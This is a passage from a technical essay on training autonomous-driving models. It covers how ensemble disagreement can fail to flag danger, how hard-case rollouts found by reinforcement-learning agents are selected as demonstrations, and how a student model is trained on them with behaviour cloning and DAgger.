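where *b* is an error that all the members share and *e*ₖ is the member's own error. The average estimate is the true value plus *b* plus the average of the *e*ₖ. When engineers subtract this average from each estimate to calculate the spread, *b* cancels. The spread can therefore be zero however large the shared error is.

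A simulator can cause such an error. Suppose its tyres always allow braking at 8 m/s², so that a car travelling at 15 m/s stops in about 14 metres. All ten members learn that the car can stop for an obstacle 20 metres ahead. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s, even though the members had agreed that braking was safe. More training in the same simulator would bring their estimates closer together without correcting the error.

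The reward can cause the same problem. In the earlier example, where going at once was worth 4.6 and waiting 3.6, every well-trained member would choose to go, and would crash one time in ten. The members would be predicting the reward correctly, but the engineers would have set the penalty for a crash too low relative to the penalty for a delay.

Members with the same network design have the same blind spots. The traffic models in Zhou and colleagues' planner receive only the four nearest road users as input. If the fifth nearest is a fast motorcycle, none of the models can predict what it will do, however many models there are.

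Engineers can expose some shared errors by varying what the members have in common, for example by training each member with a different amount of tyre grip. The members would then disagree about how to respond to an obstacle 20 metres ahead. Further training wouldn't remove that disagreement, so it would no longer measure only inexperience. It would also show that the right response depends on the road surface.

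### Vehicles the ensemble could not see

Sometimes the shared error comes from a missing observation. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) studied this with a teacher that receives the full state of a simulated highway and a student that receives only part of it. At every step, each nearby vehicle is missing from the student's observation with a probability of 10, 25 or 50 per cent, depending on the difficulty level. Training rewards the student for good driving and penalises it, with weight λ, for departing from the teacher's predicted action.

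When the student lacked experience, it was meant to copy the teacher closely. Five networks predict the student's next observation, and λ rises from 0.01 to 0.5 as their predictions diverge. The program defines low and high disagreement as the 10th and 90th percentiles from the first 800 training steps.

In practice λ fell almost to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 steps and stayed there. The paper attributes this to what it calls *observability blindness*. A hidden vehicle appears as a row of zeros, both in the networks' input and in the observation they must predict. The networks can get this part right by predicting zeros, so they agree even though the student has no information about where the vehicle is.

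With half the vehicles hidden, the student's average return over three training runs was 89.2. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.01 gave 105.6 and 96.2. The best result, 116.5, came from lowering λ linearly from 0.5 to 0.01 during training, without an ensemble. These averages give no evidence that the ensemble helped, and it added about 25 per cent to the computing time. But the averages are noisy. The adaptive method scored 98.8 in one run and 134.0 in a separate run with the same random seed, so the ranking of the methods could change with more runs.

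Blindness to hidden vehicles may not fully explain the collapse of λ. When only 10 or 25 per cent of vehicles were hidden, λ collapsed even faster, after about 1,500 steps. One likely reason is that calibration takes place in the first 800 steps, when the networks have learned very little and disagree about almost everything, so later disagreement looks low by comparison. Extending the calibration period to 2,000 steps or more didn't help.

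The paper proposes training the networks to predict the full state, which the simulator can supply, instead of the student's next observation. Missing a hidden vehicle would then count as an error. Nobody has tested this remedy, and it may not be enough. Suppose a hidden stretch of lane contains a car half the time. Because the networks are trained to minimise squared error, the best prediction for each is halfway between "car" and "no car". With enough data they would all converge on that value, and their disagreement would disappear. Networks that predict a distribution of outcomes would represent the uncertainty as chance (aleatoric uncertainty), so engineers would need to monitor that as well as disagreement.

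The experiment was also milder in one way than a real blind corner, where a parked van can hide a pedestrian for several seconds. Vehicles vanish independently at each step and the student receives its last three observations, so even at the hardest level a vehicle is missing from all three only one time in eight.

### A warning that hardly ever sounded

An ensemble can also fail to react to obviously bad driving. *Disagreement-regularised imitation learning* first clones an expert, then improves the clone by reinforcement learning, with a reward that comes from an ensemble of clones instead of being written by hand. The reward is +1 for each step where the clones agree and −1 for each step where they disagree. This assumes that clones agree only in situations that the expert demonstrated.

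*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tested this with a five-member ensemble in CarRacing, a simple top-down game of driving round a randomly generated track. Disagreement counted as high if it exceeded the 98th percentile of its values on the expert's data.

The experiment compared two kinds of learner. A Gaussian learner draws its steering and acceleration from a bell curve, so some commands fall outside the permitted range and the program clips them. A Beta learner draws them from a curve that fits inside the range. In both cases, the ensemble consisted of Gaussian clones. The table gives average scores over 100 tracks for agents that started from 20 demonstrations. A score of 900 counts as solving the game. The "best" column gives the score of the version with the highest recent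 game score during training.

| Learner | Demonstrations | Clone | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | clipped | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| Gaussian | within range | 137 | 720 | 240 |
| Beta | clipped | 758 | 572 | 241 |
| Beta | within range | 794 | 738 | 267 |

For Beta learners, disagreement mostly stayed below the threshold, even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track, so the reward was close to +1 at nearly every step. A reward that is almost the same for every action gives the agent very little basis for preferring one action over another. Training still kept changing the network, and the changes made the driving worse.

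The way the program measures disagreement may be part of the reason. For steering alone, the measure would be *a*²*V*, where *a* is the learner's steering command and *V* is the variance of the clones' commands. With a variance of 0.04, full steering of 1 scores 0.04, but gentle steering of 0.1 scores 0.0004. A learner that makes small corrections can therefore reach unfamiliar situations without crossing the threshold, however much the clones disagree. A Gaussian learner might sample a command of 2, which would score 0.16 with the same variance if the program calculated the score before clipping the command.

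The uniform reward can't explain all of the decline, because the Gaussian learners also ended up far below their best versions even though their reward sometimes turned negative. Petrazzini and Antonelo tried other versions of the reward, larger ensembles and wider networks, but none stopped the decline. Saving the best version helped, especially with a single demonstration, where the best average score rose from 216 to 348 for one set of demonstrations and from 161 to 341 for the other. But picking that version requires the game score, and the method is meant to work without it. Each result also comes from a single training run.

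For future work, they suggest ensembles of Beta clones for Beta learners, a reward that varies smoothly with disagreement instead of jumping between +1 and −1, and tests on known bad situations. Engineers could run such a test before reinforcement learning begins by deliberately driving the car off the track and checking whether the reward turns negative. If it stays positive, the ensemble isn't ready to guide training.

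### When several manoeuvres are safe

Disagreement can also be a false alarm. If a car could avoid an obstacle equally well by steering left or right, well-trained members may split evenly between the two. Their steering commands would then differ greatly, although either choice is safe. Averaging the commands would be a serious mistake, because left and right would cancel out and the car would drive straight at the obstacle.

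*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) shows how disagreement can mislead, using a 10 by 10 grid where agents move up, down, left or right towards a goal and avoid obstacles. When the goal lies diagonally ahead, two moves are equally good, so the agents' votes split even on squares they know well. A monitor that treats split votes as a warning raises a false alarm there.

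Their remedy is to replace the unfamiliar obstacle with one from training, count the votes again, and subtract the disagreement that remains from the original amount. The difference should come from the unfamiliar obstacle alone. Eilers and colleagues tested every position of the agent and the obstacle. Without a monitor, the average chance of a missed danger was 4.2 per cent. A simple vote count reduced it to 0.39 per cent, and subtracting the familiar scene reduced it to 0.25 per cent. They tuned both monitors to raise false alarms at about the same rate, roughly 11 per cent, so the comparison is fair.

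On a road, the remedy would require a program that can tell which object is unfamiliar and find a suitable replacement. Eilers and colleagues leave this to future work. A simpler check is possible for ensembles that produce value estimates. Engineers should look at the spread of those estimates before interpreting a difference in actions. Suppose five members value braking at 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9, and swerving at 7.9, 8.1, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.1. Two would brake and three would swerve, but their estimates for each action barely differ. If the estimates for swerving were 12, 3, 10, 5 and 11, the same split would be a real sign of inexperience.

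This check doesn't work for ensembles of clones, which have no value estimates. Petrazzini and Antonelo note that the problem could grow with newer policies that can represent several valid actions at once. In a simulator, engineers can find out whether a disagreement is harmless by running each member's manoeuvre from the same starting point. If every member gets through safely, the disagreement was harmless.

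### Checking a threshold

Any system that hands over to a fallback can miss a danger or brake when nothing is wrong. Lowering the threshold for handing over reduces missed dangers but adds false alarms, and needless braking can cause a crash if another car is following closely.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of familiar data controls only the rate of false alarms. Petrazzini and Antonelo's 98th-percentile threshold flags about 2 per cent of the expert's data as unfamiliar, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular share of bad driving will be flagged.

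Abouelazm and colleagues tested a similar threshold on their finished agents. The car slowed to a stop whenever aleatoric uncertainty exceeded its 90th percentile on a separate set of validation runs. The success rate rose from 73.5 to 76.1 per cent at 75 per cent traffic, and from 60.7 to 67.2 per cent in full traffic. At 75 per cent traffic the average reward fell slightly, from 0.590 to 0.571, possibly because of the extra stops. Abouelazm and colleagues did not report how many stops were unnecessary or how other percentiles would have performed.

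To measure missed dangers, engineers need *held-out cases*, which they don't use to train or tune the system. Altered versions of one recorded scene should either all be held out or all be used for training and tuning, since an agent trained on nine versions will probably find the tenth familiar. The agent drives each held-out case without the fallback, while the program records the agent's uncertainty up to the last moment when braking could have prevented a crash. A warning after that moment counts as a miss.

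Suppose 20 of 1,000 held-out runs end in a crash. A low threshold gives timely warning in 18 of those runs and a false alarm in 196 of the 980 safe ones. A high threshold gives timely warning in 12 and a false alarm in 20. If the fallback always works, the low threshold prevents six more crashes but causes 176 more needless stops, or about 29 for each additional crash prevented. That is probably worthwhile at a quiet junction but less so on a motorway. The figures are also rough because the sample contains only 20 crashes. Detecting 18 of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

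A test set full of hard cases also makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary traffic. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations. It would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every danger it caught. Engineers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary driving, separately from the detection rate on hard cases.

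Once engineers have chosen a threshold, they need to test it with the fallback switched on, using cases they did not use to choose it. Braking changes what the other vehicles do next, and it can leave the car stopped in places that were not covered in the agent's training. Retraining changes how much the ensemble's members disagree, so engineers have to repeat the test each time.

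## Selecting which solutions become demonstrations

A search through one hard case can produce hundreds of rollouts that avoid a collision. The driving model will copy whichever ones it is trained on, including a swerve that works only in the simulator, so engineers have to select the rollouts before training.

### Why a safe rollout can be a bad example

A rollout can succeed by exploiting the simulator. In many simulations, other road users replay their recorded movements and don't react to the car. If a recorded driver slowed down to look for a parking space, an agent can learn to pull out in front of that driver at that moment, and the rollout will look like a well-judged merge. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had trained only among replayed human drivers. They caused collisions in 0.2 to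 0.3 per cent of runs among replayed drivers, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of runs among copies of themselves, which did react.

A solution can also depend on privileged information, as when an agent slows down for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A van with a pedestrian behind it looks the same in camera images as one without, so a driving model that receives only those images can't learn when to slow down and may learn to do so for every van or for none.

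Other rollouts would alarm people. An agent that passes a cyclist at speed with 20 centimetres to spare avoids a collision in the simulator, but a real cyclist might swerve or fall.

Some rollouts succeed by luck, and a long search will find many of these. If a manoeuvre works once in 100 attempts and the agents try it 1,000 times, the search will produce about ten collision-free recordings of it. Engineers who see only these recordings could easily mistake the manoeuvre for a reliable one.

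### Half an hour of human driving

Agents that train only with copies of themselves (self-play) are especially likely to alarm people, because their training includes no human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) addressed this by using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues investigated how little human data would be enough.

They first cloned a small amount of human driving from Waymo's recordings. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The training program minimises

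*L* + λ × the average of *D*(clone, policy),

where *L* is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, written so that lower is better, and λ determines how much the clone counts. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It grows when the policy gives a low probability to actions that the clone rates as likely. The program calculates *D* in the situations that the policy reaches, so the clone influences the policy outside the recorded scenes too.

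Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The table shows results for 10,000 recorded scenes that the policies had not trained on. In these scenes, the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
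| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the collisions that the car caused by two-thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often. The share of runs that reached the destination without either failure stayed at about 97 per cent. The remaining collisions were much milder. With a policy anchored to the clone, 2.0 per cent of the collisions that the car caused changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3 per cent without human data. The anchored policies also took longer to finish a scene (6.4 seconds on average instead of 3.8), left larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

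Replayed traffic is a limited test of compatibility with people, because the people in it cannot react to the policy. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of runs. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that practice among changing, reactive partners makes a policy more robust, but other evidence for this is mixed. *DriveZero* (2026) found that a policy trained by self-play, with twice as many training updates, did about as well on average as one trained as the only learning vehicle.

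Engineers could screen rollouts by checking the probability a similar clone assigns to each action. Nobody appears to have tested this on hard cases. An obvious weakness is that a clone of ordinary driving will assign a low probability to an emergency swerve, as STRIVE's traffic network did to movements that led to collisions. The check would be more useful for the seconds before and after the emergency, when the car should be driving normally.

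### A selection procedure

Engineers could select demonstrations in five steps:

1. Rerun each solution with small changes to the scene.
2. Check it against traffic rules and limits on comfort.
3. Compare the solutions that different ensemble members found.
4. Remove near-duplicates, or give them less weight.
5. Send doubtful cases to people.

Published driving systems directly support steps 2 and 4. Researchers have used reruns and human reviewers for related purposes, which gives some support to steps 1 and 5. Step 3 is mostly inference. The procedure as a whole is also mostly inference, because its parts come from separate projects.

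### Rerunning solutions

If a swerve avoids a pedestrian by 10 centimetres, engineers can rerun the scene with the same agent but with the pedestrian 30 centimetres closer, the tyres slightly less grippy or the steering a tenth of a second slower. A manoeuvre that works 60 per cent of the time has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of working in 20 such reruns in a row.

Requiring a solution to succeed in all 20 reruns would discard many good ones, because a manoeuvre that works 95 per cent of the time would still fail at least once in 64 per cent of cases. Ranking solutions by the number of reruns in which they succeed makes more sense. In a very tight case, the best solution may succeed in only 12 of 20 and still be worth teaching. Prasad also ran repeated rollouts from saved game states, but to check predicted risks.

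Engineers can test whether an agent uses privileged information by rerunning the case without the hidden pedestrian. If the agent slows down only when the pedestrian is behind the van, with everything in view unchanged, its action depends on information that a real car would lack. Engineers could then keep only the part of the rollout after the pedestrian comes into view, or repeat the search with agents that receive only what the car's sensors would detect.

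### Rules and comfort

A program can check most traffic rules. *CAPS* (Mirkhani, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2025) divided long simulated routes into short segments with one scenario each and filtered out the segments that the driving program failed. Using short segments preserves more good driving, since a mistake no longer rules out the whole route.

Limits on comfort and vehicle movement need more care, because a limit that suits ordinary driving can exclude an emergency manoeuvre. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, built such a limit into a reinforcement-learning agent that plans one second ahead. The agent chooses an acceleration and a sideways position. Before turning these into a path, the program calculates the farthest the car can move sideways as

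*vT* + ½*aT*²,

where *v* is the car's current sideways speed, *T* is one second and *a* is 3 m/s². A car travelling straight ahead can therefore move 1.5 metres. If the agent asks for 3.5 metres, the program shortens the movement to 1.5.

In the earlier pedestrian example, the car had to move 1.5 metres sideways in 0.8 seconds. At 3 m/s² it would move only 0.96 metres and hit the pedestrian. PlanRL also limits braking to 3.2 m/s², which would increase the stopping distance at 15 metres per second from 14 metres to 35. These limits are reasonable for Lim and colleagues' agent, whose reward favours speeds of no more than 6 metres per second, but here they would rule out both swerving and braking as ways to save the pedestrian. For hard cases, engineers should discard only solutions that need more grip than the tyres have, and use comfort to choose between solutions that are equally safe.

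### Comparing members' solutions

Once the unreliable solutions are gone, engineers can group the rest by manoeuvre. Suppose eight members brake and two swerve. If swerving succeeds in 19 of 20 reruns and braking in only 11, the swerve is the better demonstration, even though a majority vote would favour braking. The eight members that brake may share an error, such as relying too heavily on the simulated brakes. Disagreement is useful here mainly for identifying cases that deserve more reruns.

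The closest published work, *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2024), used disagreement to handle doubtful labels. It presents ∞-Driver, a system that learns from driving videos on the web. The videos don't include the car's path, so five neural networks estimate how the camera moved between frames, and the system turns their average estimate into a path for the driving model to copy. These networks form an ensemble, but they aren't reinforcement-learning agents because they only reconstruct what a human driver did. They differ only in their random starting parameters, which worked better than more complicated ways of making them differ.

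Where the five estimates disagree strongly, ∞-Driver replaces each point on the path with the average of neighbouring points. Two filters that don't use the disagreement then remove bad examples. One removes pairs of frames if the uncertainty in the networks' predicted rotation is more than three standard deviations above average. The other removes examples that the driving model still reproduces badly after training on them. ∞-Driver stores the remaining examples with the most disagreement and trains the driving model on them repeatedly.

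Lai and colleagues trained the driving model on ten cities in turn, with room to store 3,000 examples. Its predicted positions were on average 0.66 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 0.76 metres for the best earlier method. After training on ten million web images, the errors were 1.13 and 1.18 metres respectively. These figures measure how closely the model matches human drivers, so they don't show whether it would avoid more crashes.

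A disputed solution to a hard case may likewise be either a mistake or the most useful one to teach, but engineers can find out which by rerunning the case, which they can't do with a web video. They should use ∞-Driver's smoothing carefully, because averaging neighbouring points could flatten a genuine emergency swerve.

### Duplicates and doubtful cases

Ten members that each survive 20 reruns can produce 200 nearly identical recordings. If engineers keep them all, that one case will count far more in training than a case with a single solution.

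Mirkhani and colleagues dealt with a similar imbalance by weighting examples instead of deleting them. They trained a network to sort about 563,000 examples into up to 64 clusters, using both the car's path and its surroundings. The surroundings matter because slowing down for a red light and slowing down for a crash ahead can produce the same path. They then drew each example with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its cluster, so an example in a cluster of 100 would appear 900 times as often as one in a cluster of 90,000. They report that driving score and success rate both improved by roughly 10 per cent.

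The weighting also magnifies errors. A lucky swerve in the small cluster would count 900 times as much as an ordinary example, so engineers should check the quality of the examples before they adjust the weights.

People can decide cases that the automatic checks can't settle, such as a swerve that saves a pedestrian by entering a cycle lane. Human review is slow, so it should come after automatic filtering, as in Xu and colleagues' search of Waymo's logs. People can also supply missing solutions. Mirkhani and colleagues added recordings in which the organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving test, completed each scenario manually with a perfect score.

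### When two good solutions conflict

∞-Driver can average its five estimates because each video records one real path. With a hard case, training can turn two safe solutions into an unsafe one, much as averaging the members' steering commands would. Suppose one demonstration passes an obstacle 1.5 metres to the left and another passes it 1.5 metres to the right. A model that outputs a single sideways position *y*, and learns by minimising squared error, will minimise

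(*y* + 1.5)² + (*y* − 1.5)².

The minimum is at *y* = 0, where the car drives straight into the obstacle. If 60 per cent of the demonstrations go left, the minimum shifts only 0.3 metres to the left. Minimising the absolute error is no safer when the demonstrations split evenly, because every position between the two gives the same total error of 3 metres.

Engineers can avoid this by keeping one solution for each case, but they have to choose consistently. If the model trains on passing to the left in one scene and to the right in a nearly identical one, it will still average them. A fixed rule helps, such as choosing the solution that succeeds in the most reruns and preferring braking in a tie.

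The alternative is a model that can represent several solutions. A *diffusion planner* starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a driving plan, so different starting numbers can produce plans that pass on different sides. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of planner with one that outputs a single answer. It also compares planners that output the car's position at fixed times with planners that output the path and the speed separately. Separating path and speed reduces conflict between demonstrations, because two demonstrations that follow the same path at different speeds then differ only in speed.

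| Planner | Output | Success rate | Path failures per route | Speed and traffic failures per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | positions | 51.7% | 0.185 | 0.505 |
| Single answer | path and speed | 57.4% | 0.055 | 0.447 |
| Diffusion | positions | 56.2% | 0.147 | 0.391 |
| Diffusion | path and speed | 59.4% | 0.094 | 0.423 |

With path and speed separated, diffusion raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points. The amount of data made more difference. With few training scenes, the single-answer planner did slightly better, but its progress slowed after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving up to the largest dataset. Demonstrations of hard cases are scarce at first, so it is probably better to start by keeping one solution per case. However, the planners' demonstrations all came from one expert program, and the members of an ensemble could conflict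 more often.

A model that represents both sides must also commit to one. If it chooses left and switches to right a moment later, the car may still end up in the middle. The planner in *CAPS* proposes several paths and ranks them, which helps only if the ranking stays stable from one moment to the next. Engineers can also combine several diffusion planners, as in *Using Diffusion Ensembles to Estimate Uncertainty* (2025), but they would then have to determine whether a wide spread of paths reflects several good options or a lack of experience.

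### Think2Drive and the Bench2Drive data

Bench2Drive, a widely used dataset and benchmark, shows the risks of training other models on demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning agent. *AdaWM* (2025) describes the data as 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 short clips, covering 44 kinds of scenario, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns in the CARLA simulator. The test has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long with one dangerous scenario.

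*GEMINUS* (2025) notes that an agent called Think2Drive did the driving for the dataset. It received privileged information, while the simulator recorded the sensor data that the driving models would train on. This single agent learns a world model and chooses among 30 possible actions, according to *CaRL* (2025), which includes a reimplementation of it. *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) reports that Think2Drive reached expert level in CARLA after three days of training on one graphics processor.

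Later users have trimmed the data. *ReasonPlan* (2025) started with about 230,000 frames from a subset of 1,000 clips and removed the final frames of each scenario, which left 203,353.

Holtz and colleagues decided against using the data because its labels had errors. Parked vehicles had labels in only two towns, some traffic lights had incomplete labels, and the boxes marking many signs and pedestrians were in the wrong place. If only moving cars have labels, a driving model can learn to tell parked cars from moving ones by a shortcut unrelated to how they behave. The routes and Think2Drive's code were not public, so Holtz and colleagues couldn't record the drives again to correct the errors.

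Checking only the car's actions would have missed these errors, because none of them concerns the driving itself. Engineers also have to check the sensor data and labels that accompany a demonstration.

Holtz and colleagues instead collected new data with PDM-Lite, a program that drives by hand-written rules. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) attributes its good results partly to PDM-Lite driving better than Think2Drive. But the choice of expert isn't decisive. In Holtz and colleagues' comparison, the best model trained on Think2Drive's data succeeded on 69.1 per cent of the test routes, while models trained on PDM-Lite's data ranged from 55.3 to 72.7 per cent. The models also differed in design and sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

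### No expert handles every case

Mirkhani and colleagues observe that no single expert performs consistently across all the scenarios in version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, whereas Lim and colleagues describe PDM-Lite as successfully handling every one. The two claims may differ mainly in what counts as handling a scenario. PDM-Lite has rules for each type of scenario, but its success rate was 92.27 per cent (about 17 failures in 220 routes) on Bench2Drive, which uses the same types, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

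PDM-Lite also needs different hand-tuned settings for different scenarios. Reinforcement learning could avoid that tuning, and PlanRL is a recent step in this direction. On 76 routes from the Leaderboard's first version, PlanRL succeeded in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 59 per cent for Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning expert that directly controls the steering and pedals. Without the check on sideways movement, PlanRL's rate fell to 61 per cent. In two tests with dense traffic, PlanRL succeeded in 92 per cent of runs against Roach's 73 per cent, and in 80 per cent against Roach's 65 per cent.

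A simple emergency-braking rule removed most of PlanRL's advantage on the 76 routes, raising Roach to 68 per cent and PlanRL to 70. Lim and colleagues trained and tested the agents in the same towns and did not use version 2.0, so their results don't contradict those of Mirkhani and colleagues. Even the best combination failed in nearly a third of runs, so engineers who use such experts still have to filter out failed runs. When one expert fails on a case, they can use another that succeeds. An ensemble of reinforcement-learning agents would extend this idea, but none of these projects tried one.

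### Waymo's improvement cycle

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a commercial version of this kind of selection. A program called the Critic searches the fleet's driving logs and flags poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events and adds it to the training data. It tests the improvements in its Simulator, where the Critic checks that they fix the problem. Waymo releases the new driving model only after a safety review.

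The post does not mention an ensemble or explain how Waymo generates the alternatives. It also gives no figures for how many alternatives fail the checks or how much the cycle improves the driving.

The driving model, the Simulator and the Critic all come from one large model that Waymo adapts for each task, so they could share blind spots, as the members of an ensemble can. If the original model underestimates how far a cyclist might swerve, the driving model could pass too closely, the Simulator could keep the cyclist on a straight line, and the Critic could approve the result. Waymo has some protection because its cars check each planned path with a separate program, and the logs record how real cyclists behave.

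## Training the driving model on the agents' solutions

Engineers use the chosen demonstrations to train the driving model. The agent that solved the hard case is the *teacher*, and the driving model is the *student*. The simplest method trains the student on the teacher's recorded actions. In a more demanding method, the student drives in the simulator while the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the student gets into.

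### Copying actions and copying probabilities

Behaviour cloning adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

*L*(θ) = −(average over the demonstrations of log π_θ(*a* | *s*)),

where π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the student gives to the demonstrated action *a* in situation *s*. An action with a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.7 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on demonstrated actions that the student would rarely take. If the student outputs a bell curve of steering angles with a fixed width, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared steering error.

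A recorded action is only one of the things the teacher might have done. If the teacher is a neural network that outputs probabilities, the student can learn from all of them by minimising

*L*(θ) = average over *s* of the sum over *a* of π_T(*a* | *s*) log [π_T(*a* | *s*) / π_θ(*a* | *s*)],

where π_T is the teacher's policy. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cornelisse and colleagues used to keep their policy close to human driving. Suppose the teacher gives braking a probability of 0.6 and swerving 0.4. The loss is zero if the student gives the same probabilities, and about 0.31 if it gives 0.9 and 0.1. A single recording of the teacher braking would instead push the student towards braking every time.

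The teacher's probabilities don't measure how safe each action is, however. Many reinforcement-learning methods reward some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring, and the student may copy this randomness. Agents like those of Hoel and colleagues output value estimates instead of probabilities. Engineers would have to convert these, for example by making each action's probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where *Q* is the action's estimated value and τ is a number the engineers choose. If the only options are braking, worth 8, and swerving, worth 7, braking gets a probability of 73 per cent when τ is 1 and almost 100 per cent when τ is 0.1. The choice of τ therefore largely determines what the student learns.

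### Giving rare cases more weight

A few hundred demonstrations would have almost no effect among millions of ordinary clips, so engineers have to give them extra weight. They can do this by minimising

(1 − *w*) × *L*_ordinary + *w* × *L*_hard,

where *w* is the share of training devoted to hard cases. A large *w* can distort ordinary driving, because it changes how common danger appears to be.

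Suppose that one in every 1,000 cars that drift towards the lane marking crosses it. The agents practised only on cases where the car crosses, so in their demonstrations they brake at the first sign of drift. In the other 999 cases, human drivers did not brake. A driving model trained on both, with every case weighted equally, would brake for about one drifting car in 1,000. If engineers count each crossing case 1,000 times, the model will brake for about half of all drifting cars, almost always needlessly.

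Engineers can reduce this effect by giving the agents harmless versions of each hard case, in which the car drifts and then returns to its lane. The agents then have a reason to wait for a clearer sign of danger, and the student can learn what distinguishes the two versions. Engineers can also limit the extra weight to the seconds when the hard case requires unusual driving.

Another way to protect the student's ordinary behaviour is to train it to repeat that behaviour. *Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with robot arms. Half of each training batch came from the difficult phases of a task, where a specialist supplied the actions. The other half came from easy phases, where the student learned to repeat actions that it or its earlier version had taken. This also preserves any faults in the easy phases, so the method suits a model whose ordinary driving is already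 good.

Training on hard cases can make ordinary driving worse, as it did for Rempe and colleagues' planner, so engineers have to test ordinary driving separately, whatever the weighting.

### Why copying errors can grow

Suppose a drive lasts *T* steps, and each step costs 1 if the student is driving badly and 0 otherwise. As long as the student is on the teacher's path, it takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, because the demonstrations contain nothing like the situations that follow. A first mistake at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 steps, so the expected cost is at most

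ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

If the student never recovers from a mistake, an error rate of 0.001 per step gives an average of about 5 bad steps in a 100-step drive. About 90 per cent of drives would contain no mistake, and the rest would average about 51 bad steps. If the student always recovered after one step, the average across all drives would be only 0.1 bad steps. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the average with recovery but roughly quadruples it without.

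The bound is usually given as ε*T*², which is 10 in this example, because errors may cluster early in the drive. A student that goes wrong only at the first step, 10 per cent of the time, also has an average error rate of 0.001. Its expected cost is 0.1 × 100, or 10.

*DAgger*, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced, trains the student on situations that the student itself reaches. Its bound grows only in proportion to *T*. To see why, imagine that the student drives the first part of a route and the teacher drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes a difference only if the student takes a wrong action at that step. Let ε now be the probability of a wrong action in situations that the student reaches, and let *u* be the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher drives from then on. Each move adds at most *u*ε to the expected cost. It takes *T* moves to give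 the student the whole drive, so the total is at most

*u*ε*T*.

If the teacher can always recover at a cost of three bad steps, the bound is 3 × 0.001 × 100, or 0.3.

This result assumes that the student has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which are often harder than those on the teacher's path. DAgger can achieve this with enough rounds of training if the student can reproduce the teacher's actions from its own observations, but the guarantee applies to the best version from all the rounds, which may not be the last.

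The teacher also has to be able to recover quickly from the student's mistakes, which is often impossible near a crash. In the earlier example, the car had 0.8 seconds to avoid the pedestrian. If the student starts to swerve half a second late, the teacher can't undo the mistake. If one mistake can spoil all 100 steps, *u* is 100 and DAgger's bound is also 10. DAgger should therefore help most with the small errors that build up before an emergency, such as drifting out of position or approaching too fast.

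Both bounds are upper limits, not predictions of how often a real car will crash. A cloned student that recovers from most mistakes may do far better than its limit. The bounds also depend on how many decisions the car makes each second. At ten decisions a second, 100 steps last ten seconds. At 20 a second, the same ten seconds would take 200 steps, and the quadratic bound would quadruple if the error rate per decision stayed the same, although the driving might be no more dangerous. Both bounds limit only how much worse the student does than the teacher, so they don't guarantee good driving if the teacher drives badly.

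### Letting the student drive

Training in which the student drives and the teacher supplies the actions is called *on-policy distillation*, and DAgger is its best-known form. For a set of hard cases, it could work as follows:

1. Clone the selected demonstrations, so that the student drives well enough to reach useful situations.
2. Start the simulator a few seconds before a hard case. At each step, let the teacher drive with probability β and the student drive otherwise.
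3. In every situation on the way, store the student's observation together with the action the teacher would take.
4. Add these records to those from all earlier rounds, and retrain the student on the whole collection.
5. Lower β and repeat from step 2 until the student stops improving on a separate set of cases.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives formulas for sharing control in step 2 and pooling data in step 4. Pooling trains the student to do well in all the situations met so far, whereas most reinforcement learning fits only fresh data.

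If the student drifts too far out on a bend, as in the earlier example of covariate shift, the teacher supplies the steering needed to return to the lane, and the next version of the student trains on that correction.

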